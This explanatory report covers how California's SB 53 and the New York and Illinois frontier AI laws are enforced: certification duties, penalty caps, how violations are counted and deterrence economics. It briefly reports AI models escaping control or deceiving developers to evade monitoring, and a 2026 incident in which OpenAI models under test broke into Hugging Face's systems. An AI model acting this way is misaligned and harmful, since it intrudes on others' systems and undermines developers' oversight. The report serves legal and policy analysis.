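# How frontier AI laws built on self-certification are enforced

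## What developers certify under frontier AI laws

Frontier AI laws govern the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. California, New York and Illinois have each passed one. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed a first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on December 19, 2025 and an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which phases in its duties over 2027 and 2028.

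All three laws rely on self-certification. The developer assesses its own compliance and states the result, and no official has to approve anything before a model goes on sale. Income taxpayers similarly calculate what they owe and file a signed return without waiting for an inspector to check the arithmetic. Enforcement comes later, if someone discovers that a return is missing or false.

In the United States, a new medicine needs approval before release, and the drug company cannot sell it until its evidence satisfies a regulator. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer may publish its safety report on the same day it releases the model, and the state has no say in whether the release goes ahead. If something is wrong with the report, the state has to discover that and show it. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis prepared for a September 2025 hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy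 and Consumer Protection told legislators that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. Developers have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Fourteen months later, Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, still found no substantive standard in California that a frontier model must meet before release.

California deliberately chose light regulation. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety testing, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report led to SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, sets out the reasoning for this approach, which is that companies hold most of the technical expertise and rules written too early may entrench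 bad practice, so the state should let firms design their own safeguards, make them disclose the evidence, and check it. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

### Which risks and which developers

The duties all turn on the term "catastrophic risk", which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things:

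- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes harm from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. Many of the harms people worry about from AI, such as biased decisions or harm to individual chatbot users, therefore fall outside these laws unless the harm reaches that scale.

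A developer's duties depend on how much computing it uses to train a model and how much revenue it has. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any further training such as fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The heavier duties and SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer must still publish a short report on each model and notify the state of serious incidents, but it faces no civil penalty under SB 53 if it fails to do so.

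The computing threshold is a weaker guide to a model's capability than it once was, as Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains. When European legislators were drafting the EU's AI Act, the initial training run made up 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, and more compute reliably meant a stronger model. Developers now get much of their improvement from other methods, such as training on data generated by another model, and regulators' compute counts often miss these methods. SB 53 counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it has no express rule for compute used to generate training data. The developer also holds the compute figures, so it in effect certifies whether the law applies to it at all. The legislature seems to have noticed these problems, since it told California's Department of Technology to recommend each year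 whether to update the definitions and to consider how far an outsider could verify them.

### The duties under SB 53

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish on its website a frontier AI framework, which describes how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The statute lists ten topics the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which the developer would regard a model's capabilities as dangerous, the safeguards it applies once a model reaches them, its use of outside evaluators, and its security against theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The framework must also cover the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model evades oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

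The statute does not specify how demanding the answers must be. It requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each topic, so one company can set a low threshold for danger and strict safeguards while another sets a high threshold and loose ones. Each must then comply with its own text, so the company that promised more has more ways to break the law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" the same topics. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats the two framework duties as identical, and it is hard to know whether a court would give the extra words any weight.

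A developer publishes a **transparency report** with each new frontier model, or substantially modified version of an old one, no later than the day of release. For smaller frontier developers, the report covers basics such as the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and contact details. Large frontier developers also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps they took to follow the framework. They may put all this in the system card, a technical document that companies already tend to publish with a model. They may also redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided they describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

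**Summaries of internal-use assessments.** A company can use a powerful model in its own research for months before releasing it to customers, and no transparency report is due during that time. To cover this period, California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary every three months of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing, whereas in New York the regulator has to agree to the change. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, an earlier draft of the California bill would have required publication, but the version that passed exempts the summaries from public records requests.

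**Incident reports.** Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must notify an appropriate authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours. Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents.

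SB 53 defines the incidents that developers must report narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also qualifies. The only kind of incident that can occur before anyone is hurt is a model deceiving its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge whether an episode meets that last condition.

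**Truthful statements.** A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. A large frontier developer also must not make such a statement about whether it is following its framework. The rule does not apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This duty gives the other documents their force, because a company can be liable for what it publishes about its own safety work.

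### The three laws compared

New York and Illinois adopted most of this text, including its definitions. Their main changes are faster incident reporting, a registration form for large frontier developers and, only in Illinois, a mandatory outside audit. The table is based on the statutes, including the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It is consistent with a comparison chart in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) on the points both cover.

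| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Frontier developers (over 10^26 operations); heavier duties for large ones (over $500 million revenue) | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds |
| Published documents | Framework; transparency report with each model | Same | Same, plus summary and redacted copy of the audit report |
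| Filings with the state | Internal-use risk summaries; incident reports within 15 days | Internal-use risk summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure statement every two years | Internal-use risk summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; yearly disclosure statement; redacted audit report |
| Where filings go | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident and audit reports also to the Attorney General |
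| Who may sue for penalties | Attorney General only | Attorney General; no private right of action | Attorney General only |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Outside audit required | No | No | Yes, yearly from 2028 |
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 (disclosure statement); January 1, 2028 (framework and audit) |

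California, New York and Illinois all keep the 24-hour rule for imminent danger. In Illinois, developers send incident reports directly to the Attorney General, who alone can sue. In New York, they send them to the financial regulator, which must consider passing them on to the Attorney General. In California, developers have to report only to the Office of Emergency Services, but either that office or the Attorney General may forward reports to other parts of government.

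### The three steps of enforcement

Every route for enforcing these laws requires someone to learn of a violation, prove it, and impose a sanction. If any step fails, that route produces no penalty. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. It then skips the test to meet a launch date, but describes the assessment as complete in its transparency report.

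**Learning of the violation.** Some breaches are visible to anyone. If a large frontier developer releases a model with no transparency report, anyone can see from its website that the report is missing. If the developer reports a test it never ran, the report looks the same as it would if the test had taken place, and the people who know otherwise work for the company. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes this its central complaint. The group points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. Ziosi describes the approach more favorably, as one that gives government bodies the power to verify what companies claim. The text of the statute supports the critics. It requires the Office of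 Emergency Services to review the incident reports that developers send, but it gives no agency the power to inspect a developer's records or models.

To win a lawsuit, the Attorney General would need evidence of what the framework required and of what the company did. Nearly all the evidence of what the company did is on its own systems, including test logs, messages between staff, and the minutes of the meeting where someone decided to go ahead. SB 53's only record-keeping rule covers the unredacted text of documents that a developer has published with redactions, so developers have no duty under the law to keep their test logs.

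**Imposing a sanction.** In California, a court sets the penalty according to the severity of the violation, up to $1 million. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for each repeat violation. Legislators in California and New York arrived at these caps by cutting higher ones. SB 53 itself gives no one the power to order the model off the market, so the developer in the example could pay the maximum and keep selling it.

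Only the registration form can be enforced more quickly, without a suit by the Attorney General. On this form, called a disclosure statement, a large frontier developer in New York or Illinois must list its name, addresses, principal owners and contacts. If the statement is missing or false, the regulator can levy $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026) and the matching Illinois provision. The regulator keeps the list of who has filed, so it can spot a missing name itself. A company that failed to file for a full year would owe $365,000.

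## What counts as a violation and how violations are counted

SB 53 sets its penalty in a single sentence, in section 22757.15 of California's Business and Professions Code. A large frontier developer owes a civil penalty if it does any of four things:

- fails to publish or send a "compliant document" that the act requires;
- makes one of the false or misleading statements that the act forbids;
- fails to report a critical safety incident as required;
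- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

The amount depends on "the severity of the violation" and cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

Because the act requires documents to be "compliant," a developer whose framework skips one of the ten required topics, or whose transparency report leaves out the results of a risk assessment, is as liable as one that published nothing. This requirement does little to ensure quality, though, because the act sets no standard for what the documents describe.

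Some duties in the act carry no penalty. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full text for five years, but destroying it early is not one of the four triggers for a penalty. Failing to review the framework each year is not a trigger either, unless the developer has promised the review in the framework.

The act also leaves "severity" undefined. California's Unfair Competition Law, the state's general statute against unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, lists factors for judges to weigh when they set a penalty, including how serious, persistent and willful the misconduct was, how long it lasted, and the defendant's assets and net worth. SB 53 has no such list. A wealthy developer could argue that "severity of the violation" refers to what it did, so its wealth is irrelevant. The Attorney General could reply that a judge cannot set a meaningful penalty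 without considering the developer's finances. The text supports the developer slightly better but does not settle the question.

Section 22757.15 penalizes only "a large frontier developer", so smaller frontier developers have duties but face no fine under it. Because size depends on the previous year's revenue, a new company could raise billions from investors, train a model above the computing threshold, lie about the model's dangers before making any sales, and owe no penalty under that section. The California Legislature preserved remedies under other laws, so the Attorney General could still try the state's consumer-protection statutes.

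### The good-faith exemption

The ban on misleading statements exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A developer would not qualify for the exemption if it believed a statement without checking it, or if it made a plausible statement that it privately disbelieved. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the exemption was one of several changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Another cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

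The good-faith exemption applies only to statements. Suppose a company sincerely misreads its framework and skips a safeguard that the framework requires. Its public claim to have complied may be exempt, but good faith is no defense for failing to follow the framework. It is also no defense for a missing document or an unreported incident. Good faith could still reduce the penalty, since a judge would probably regard an honest mistake as less severe than a deliberate violation.

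The act does not specify who has to prove good faith, although it does assign the burden of proof in whistleblower cases. Once an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

### The incentive to write a vague framework

Under the fourth trigger, a developer must meet a standard it wrote itself. A company that promises to run a named test on every model, with a minimum number of hours for outside evaluators, breaks the law if it gives them one hour less. A competitor that promises only "appropriate testing" can do the same amount of work without breaking the law. Developers can therefore reduce their legal risk by making vaguer promises.

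OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains both kinds of promise. It sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical, in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified suitable safeguards. An outsider with access to the company's records could check whether work stopped. For a High model, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether they do, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its recommendation. An appendix gives examples of safeguards, but OpenAI says they are not a definitive checklist. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the same group decides. To prove a breach of these parts, the Attorney General would have to challenge the group's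 judgment, which is much harder than showing that a promised test never took place.

A developer can also lower its standards. It has to publish and justify the change, but nothing in SB 53 requires the new text to be as strict as the old. OpenAI's framework already lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the competitor and not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

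A framework can only become so vague, because a developer has to write something on each of the ten required topics and the text is public. Customers, researchers and journalists can compare it with a competitor's, and a company that deletes a firm commitment has to publish its reasons. The legislature hoped for this effect. In the act's findings, it complained that voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient across developers, and hoped that greater transparency would help to "recognize leading safety practices". But publicity can only embarrass a company into being specific, and doesn't make the company liable for being vague.

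OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Soon afterward, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, called the new text clearly better than the old but "underspecified". The post said the framework didn't state what level of assurance safeguards had to meet, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that several experts had compared a July 2026 incident with the published definition of Critical and thought it matched. OpenAI models under test had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. One of the experts, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, said OpenAI could disagree because the definition refers to previously unknown software flaws "of all severity levels",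 and it was unclear whether the flaws in this incident were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold.

The following month, OpenAI announced that an upcoming model called Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks and that it had paused some internal work on the model (Fortune, 2026). If this was the framework's Critical level, a definite promise changed what the company did. But "some internal work" is narrower than "further development", so even the framework's plainest sentence is open to dispute.

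### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

SB 53 had been in effect for less than six weeks when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but applied the label as a precaution because the model had passed the company's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity evaluations.

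Under the framework, a High rating in cybersecurity requires, among other things, safeguards "against misalignment" in any "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards are meant to protect the company in case the model deceives it or works around its controls while staff are using the model. The framework sets no further condition for this requirement.

But the next column of the same table, which describes the risk, warns of models that could bypass OpenAI's monitoring "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI uses "long-range autonomy" to mean the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for a cyberattack, without human direction.

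*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes both sides of the dispute. The Midas Project argued that, as the requirement was written, OpenAI needed the misalignment safeguards because the model was High, and that it did not appear to have put them in place before release. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated, and said it was confident that it was complying with SB 53. In the system card, OpenAI had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous", explained what it was intended to mean and promised to clarify it in future versions. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous and thought OpenAI was making excuses for not following its plan.

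The text favors the Midas Project, though not overwhelmingly. The words about autonomy appear in the description of the risk but not in the requirement beside it. OpenAI also has a separate table on long-range autonomy, which already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has High capability in any of the three areas. If the cybersecurity requirement applied only to autonomous models, it would add little to that table. Well before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said that High cybersecurity capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards. OpenAI's best argument is the column heading, which calls the requirements "risk-specific safeguard guidelines". If each safeguard is meant to address the risk described beside it, and that risk depends on autonomy, then the safeguard applies only to autonomous models.

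Before imposing a penalty, a court would have to establish that the *Preparedness Framework* was the document OpenAI had adopted as its frontier AI framework under SB 53, and that GPT-5.3-Codex was trained with enough computing power to count as a frontier model. The act doesn't say how to interpret a framework, so the court would also have to decide whether its words mean what an ordinary reader would take them to mean or what the company intended. If the company's intention governs, a developer can explain away a breach afterward. Judges often resolve doubts against the party that drafted the document in contract disputes, which would hurt OpenAI here, but in favor of the defendant in penalty cases.

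If the Midas Project's reading were accepted, OpenAI would struggle to show that it had met the requirement anyway. The system card says that OpenAI monitors its internal use of its coding models, but only by reviewing activity after the fact. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring could not prevent harm in the way a safeguards report on internal deployment would require.

If OpenAI's reading won, the next question would be whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgment. The results in the system card are mixed. In an outside test by the security firm Irregular, the model solved none of the challenges that required planning and carrying out a multi-stage attack. But OpenAI itself said the model's performance on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US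 government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the absence of an ability it had no good way to measure. That is a fair criticism of OpenAI's reasoning, but in a lawsuit the Attorney General would normally have to prove the violation.

If OpenAI had misread its own framework, the good-faith exemption might still cover its public statements about compliance as honest and reasonable, but it would not cover the missing safeguards. A court might also have to decide whether the clarifying note in the system card changed the framework or explained what it had always meant. OpenAI had to publish and justify a modified version within 30 days only if the note changed the framework.

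In February, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project raised the subject again after the July break-in, when Johnston argued that the models involved clearly did have long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Those models were newer and more capable than GPT-5.3-Codex, so their behavior proves little about it.

Official action came in the autumn, when the California Department of Justice subpoenaed OpenAI for evidence in an investigation that had begun with the Hugging Face incident (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In mid-November the state sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the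 Wild West*, 2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) also emphasizes the allegation that OpenAI made deceptive claims about safety. The suit is too recent to have produced a ruling on how to read a framework.

### How California courts count violations

In February Nolan reported that penalties could run into the millions, depending on the severity and duration of the violation. Section 22757.15 mentions severity but not duration, and the act does not define a violation. The penalty for a long breach therefore depends on whether a court treats it as one violation or many.

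The wording of three of the four triggers suggests a unit for counting violations: a document the developer fails to publish, a statement it makes or an incident it fails to report. The fourth trigger applies when a developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and its wording suggests no unit. A judge might count one violation for the whole framework, or one for each broken promise, each model or each day.

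California judges have faced this problem for decades under two older statutes, the Unfair Competition Law and the False Advertising Law. Both allow a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation but don't define a violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson*, the California Court of Appeal (2022) reviewed the main precedents. The state had sued Johnson & Johnson and its subsidiary Ethicon over surgical mesh implanted in women to treat incontinence and prolapse. The trial judge found that Ethicon had played down the risks, including chronic pain, for 17 years in instruction leaflets for doctors and in marketing material.

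The judge counted every misleading leaflet and marketing communication separately. That came to 153,351 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and 121,844 of the False Advertising Law. At $1,250 each, half the maximum penalty, the total was just under $344 million. Ethicon wanted the judge to count days instead, or to base the count on how many patients had needed another operation.

The appeal depended largely on *Olson*, a 1979 decision about a real estate agent who had placed a misleading advertisement in newspapers on eight occasions. The prosecutor wanted to count every copy printed as a violation. The *Olson* court refused, because the circulation of the *Los Angeles Times* alone could have produced a penalty of more than $2.5 billion under each statute, which would have violated due process. But it also rejected the trial judge's rule of one violation per edition. It counted at least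 one violation per publication, plus one for each person who read the advertisement or responded to it, so that the number would bear some relation to what the advertiser stood to gain.

Later courts let the state count more violations when the advertiser had chosen its audience. In *Morse* (1993), a lawyer had mailed misleading offers to homeowners, and the court approved a penalty for each letter without proof that anyone had read it. In *JTH Tax* (2013), a judge based the count on a percentage of the audience for a tax company's television and newspaper advertisements. The California Court of Appeal treated Ethicon's case like these because the company had aimed its material at doctors and likely patients. The court held that the trial judge had not abused the broad discretion judges have over how to count violations, but it did not hold that counting communications was the only correct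 method.

The appeal court threw out the trial judge's penalties for thousands of sales conversations because there was too little evidence of what the salespeople had told the doctors. This cut the total penalty to about $302 million, which at $1,250 per violation means roughly 33,600 fewer violations. But the court accepted an estimate of how many printed brochures had reached patients, partly because Ethicon had no better figure. The state's accountant had based the estimate on sales representatives' orders. An Attorney General counting statements under SB 53 would similarly need evidence of what each one contained, but might not need a perfect record of who received it.

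The court also rejected Ethicon's argument that the total was an unconstitutionally excessive fine. It considered how culpable the company was, how the penalty compared with the harm and with penalties under similar statutes, and whether the company could pay. Johnson & Johnson was worth more than $70 billion, and the reduced penalty was less than half of one percent of that. Ethicon argued that it had no fair warning, but the court disagreed because the maximum penalty per violation had been in the statute for decades.

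The California Supreme Court declined to review the decision in July 2022, according to Johnson & Johnson's (2022) petition to the US Supreme Court, which also declined to hear the case. Johnson & Johnson argued there that the threat of enormous penalties was forcing companies to settle and discouraging them from lawful speech, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *February Consumer Protection Article of the Month*. California replied that the penalty was only $1,250 per violation.

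That reply would be much weaker under SB 53, where the maximum penalty per violation is $1 million, 400 times the $2,500 in the older statutes. Under those statutes, a judge has to count many violations to reach a sum that a large company would notice. The higher maximum in SB 53 gives a judge less reason to do that and more reason to worry about due process. The *Johnson & Johnson* decision shows that a California court may count each communication as a separate violation, but it is weak evidence that a court would do so under SB 53.

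### One breach counted three ways

The developer in the earlier example skips the biological-weapons test it promised for a new model and describes the test as complete in its transparency report. Suppose it also sends a safety summary with the same claim to 400 business customers, then runs the test and corrects the record after 90 days.

| Unit of counting | Violations | Maximum in California | Maximum in New York or Illinois |
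|---|---|---|---|
| The broken promise and the false report | 2 | $2 million | $4 million |
| Each day until the correction | 90 | $90 million | $268 million |
| The broken promise, the report and each summary sent | 402 | $402 million | $1.2 billion |

The New York and Illinois figures assume that every violation after the first in the same lawsuit counts as a repeat and so carries the $3 million maximum.

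The most likely count is two violations, one for the skipped test and one for the false report. This follows the wording of the triggers and has some support in *Johnson & Johnson*, where the court let the same misconduct count under two separate statutes. A judge might still treat the two as a single episode, which would halve the maximum penalty in California.

There is less support for counting each day as a violation. SB 53 sets no daily penalty, whereas New York and Illinois legislators expressly included one for a missing disclosure statement. Counting each summary has better precedent, because the developer sent the summaries to chosen customers, much as the lawyer in *Morse* sent mail to homeowners. But the penalty for 400 messages would then be $400 million, compared with at most $1 million under the Unfair Competition Law.

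The judge does not have to impose a high penalty just because the count is high, since the penalty for each violation depends on its severity, up to the cap. For example, 402 violations at $5,000 each would total $2.01 million, slightly more than the maximum for two violations.

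## Whether a $1 million fine can deter a frontier developer

A maximum penalty of $1 million is probably enough to make a frontier developer file its paperwork, but on its own it is far too small to make one delay a release worth tens of millions of dollars. Bad publicity might add enough deterrence, but studies of other industries suggest that it does so only for some kinds of misconduct.

### How the caps fell

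The penalty in SB 53 changed at least twice before the bill passed. In an early analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it only as "an unspecified civil penalty". A later version tiered the penalties by the severity of the violation, up to $10 million. By September 2025 amendments had replaced the tiers with the single $1 million cap, which the committee called "much more lenient" than the penalties in the vetoed SB 1047. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train a model, or 30 percent for repeat offenses. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum for a first offense would have been roughly $10 million or more.

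It is unclear who asked for the cut. When the San Francisco Public Press, a local newsroom, asked the staff of the bill's author, state Senator Scott Wiener, a spokesperson replied that they were "unable to answer". But Wiener's communications director said the late changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told the committee that even $1 million was excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and might punish developers who had acted in good faith. They wanted the state to pursue only material failures. They also wanted companies to have at least 60 days to fix a violation before any penalty, but the final act has no such grace period.

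Critics of the cut pointed to the companies' wealth. The San Francisco Public Press put the combined market value of the five Bay Area companies that SB 53 covers at nearly $5.7 trillion. But Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology, told the Public Press that even a low fine sends a message to companies that think in terms of transactions. She said "there's absolutely no reason to comply" without any financial penalty.

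New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendment of March 2026 cut these to $1 million and $3 million. Morrison Foerster describes the amendment as a move toward California's law that could make it easier for companies to comply in several states at once. Easier compliance is a good reason for two states to impose the same duties but a weaker one for a low cap, because a company can follow identical rules in both states whatever the penalty for breaking them.

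### What a fine has to outweigh

Economists who study deterrence start with how much the violator gains. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) founded this line of work by treating the decision to break a law as a gamble that offers a gain and risks punishment.

Call the gain from a violation g, the fine F, and the probability that the firm ends up paying it p. A firm that breaks the rule keeps g either way and loses F with probability p, so on average it comes out ahead by g − pF. If it complies, it gains nothing. A firm that weighs only money, and is indifferent to risk, will therefore comply when

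p × F ≥ g

The left side of the condition is the expected penalty. The firm's wealth does not appear on either side, so the critics' comparison with market values is not quite the relevant one. A $1 million fine that a trillion-dollar company is sure to pay will deter it from a violation worth $500,000. Size matters indirectly, because a company that sells more gains more from an extra week of sales.

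Becker noted that a government can spend less on policing if it catches fewer offenders but fines each of them more. California's cap of $1 million per violation limits how far the state can raise fines to make up for catching fewer offenders. Even if the Attorney General hired enough investigators to catch every violation, the expected penalty for one violation would be at most $1 million. A developer's total expected penalty can exceed that only if there is more than one violation.

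In *Punitive Damages* (1998), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell proposed instead that the penalty should equal the harm divided by p, the probability that a violator pays. If a violation does $10 million of harm and violators pay one time in four, the penalty should be $40 million, so that over many violations firms pay for all the harm they do.

A penalty based on gain is meant to stop the violation altogether, while one based on harm makes the developer pay for the harm it does to others and lets it choose whether to go ahead. Suppose an early release is worth $41 million to a developer and does $10 million of expected harm to everyone else. Under the harm-based penalty, the developer would release early and pay, and many economists would call that the right result because the gain exceeds the harm. A legislator who has ordered developers to comply with their own frameworks presumably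 does not want them to violate those frameworks and pay the penalty, so the legislator would have to base the penalty on the gain.

The harm-based rule has one practical advantage, which Polinsky and Shavell explained in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim or the Gain to the Injurer?* (1994). If a court underestimates a firm's gain even slightly, the firm still profits after a gain-based penalty and goes ahead, however much harm it causes. When the harm is far greater than the gain, a court can greatly underestimate the harm and a harm-based penalty will still deter. This advantage is smaller for AI because nobody has good estimates of how much a skipped test adds to the risk of a catastrophe, while the developer has the best estimates of what an early release is worth.

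SB 53 treats property damage as catastrophic only if it exceeds $1 billion. If skipping a test adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of damage just over that threshold, the expected harm is about $1 million, and the cap is about right as long as the state catches every such violation. If the state catches one in three, the penalty should be $3 million. If the added chance is one in a hundred and the state still catches one in three, the penalty should be $30 million, which was New York's old maximum for repeat offenses. The same reasoning supports the trade groups on true paperwork errors. A wrong contact address does almost no harm, so it deserves a small penalty, and SB 53 already lets a judge impose one.

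SB 53 fines a developer for breaching its duties, such as the duty to follow its own framework, whether or not anyone is hurt. The San Francisco Public Press divided the $1 million maximum by the 50 people in the law's definition of a catastrophe to get $20,000 per life. That would be an absurd price for a life, but the fine is for the breach and does not put a price on deaths. Victims of a disaster would have to rely on other laws.

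### A release ten days early

Every figure in this example is an assumption. A developer has $30 billion in yearly revenue, or about $1 million every 17.5 minutes. Its framework requires a test that takes ten days. The developer skips the test, releases the model ten days sooner, and earns 5 percent more on each of those days than its old model would have brought in. Ten days of revenue with the old model would be about $822 million, so the extra 5 percent is about $41 million.

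Even if the state were sure to win, a court would have to find about 41 violations and impose the maximum fine for each to cancel that gain of about $41 million. If violators pay only one time in five, the number rises to about 206. But a court would most likely count a skipped test and a false report about it as two violations. A $2 million fine, even if certain, would offset the gain from less than 12 hours of early release. Once their laws are in force, New York and Illinois could each add up to $4 million for the same two violations. A developer fined the maximum in all three states would owe $10 million and still be about $31 million ahead.

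The example counts revenue, but the developer's incentive depends on profit. Serving more customers costs money, and some of the extra sales would have come ten days later anyway. But if only a tenth of the extra revenue were profit, the gain would still be about $4.1 million, twice the likely maximum penalty in California. The example also leaves out the money the developer saves by not running the test and any customers it wins from a slower competitor and keeps.

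Real developers are now larger than the one in the example. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaks. Its quarterly revenue first reached $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Forlini (2026), in Fortune's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reported that annualized revenue was about $50 billion by the end of November, roughly the same as two months before. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reported that investors had put in money early that month at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Forlini adds that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering the valuation it sought.

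Anthropic went public in November at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). Its value briefly passed $2 trillion on the first day of trading (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). By December 4 the shares were 45 percent above the offer price, which valued the company at about $2.2 trillion. Its sales were running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026).

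Both yearly rates are run rates, an informal measure that extends a recent period's sales over twelve months. The table combines them with the example's other assumptions, so it shows the scale of the incentive, not what either company would gain.

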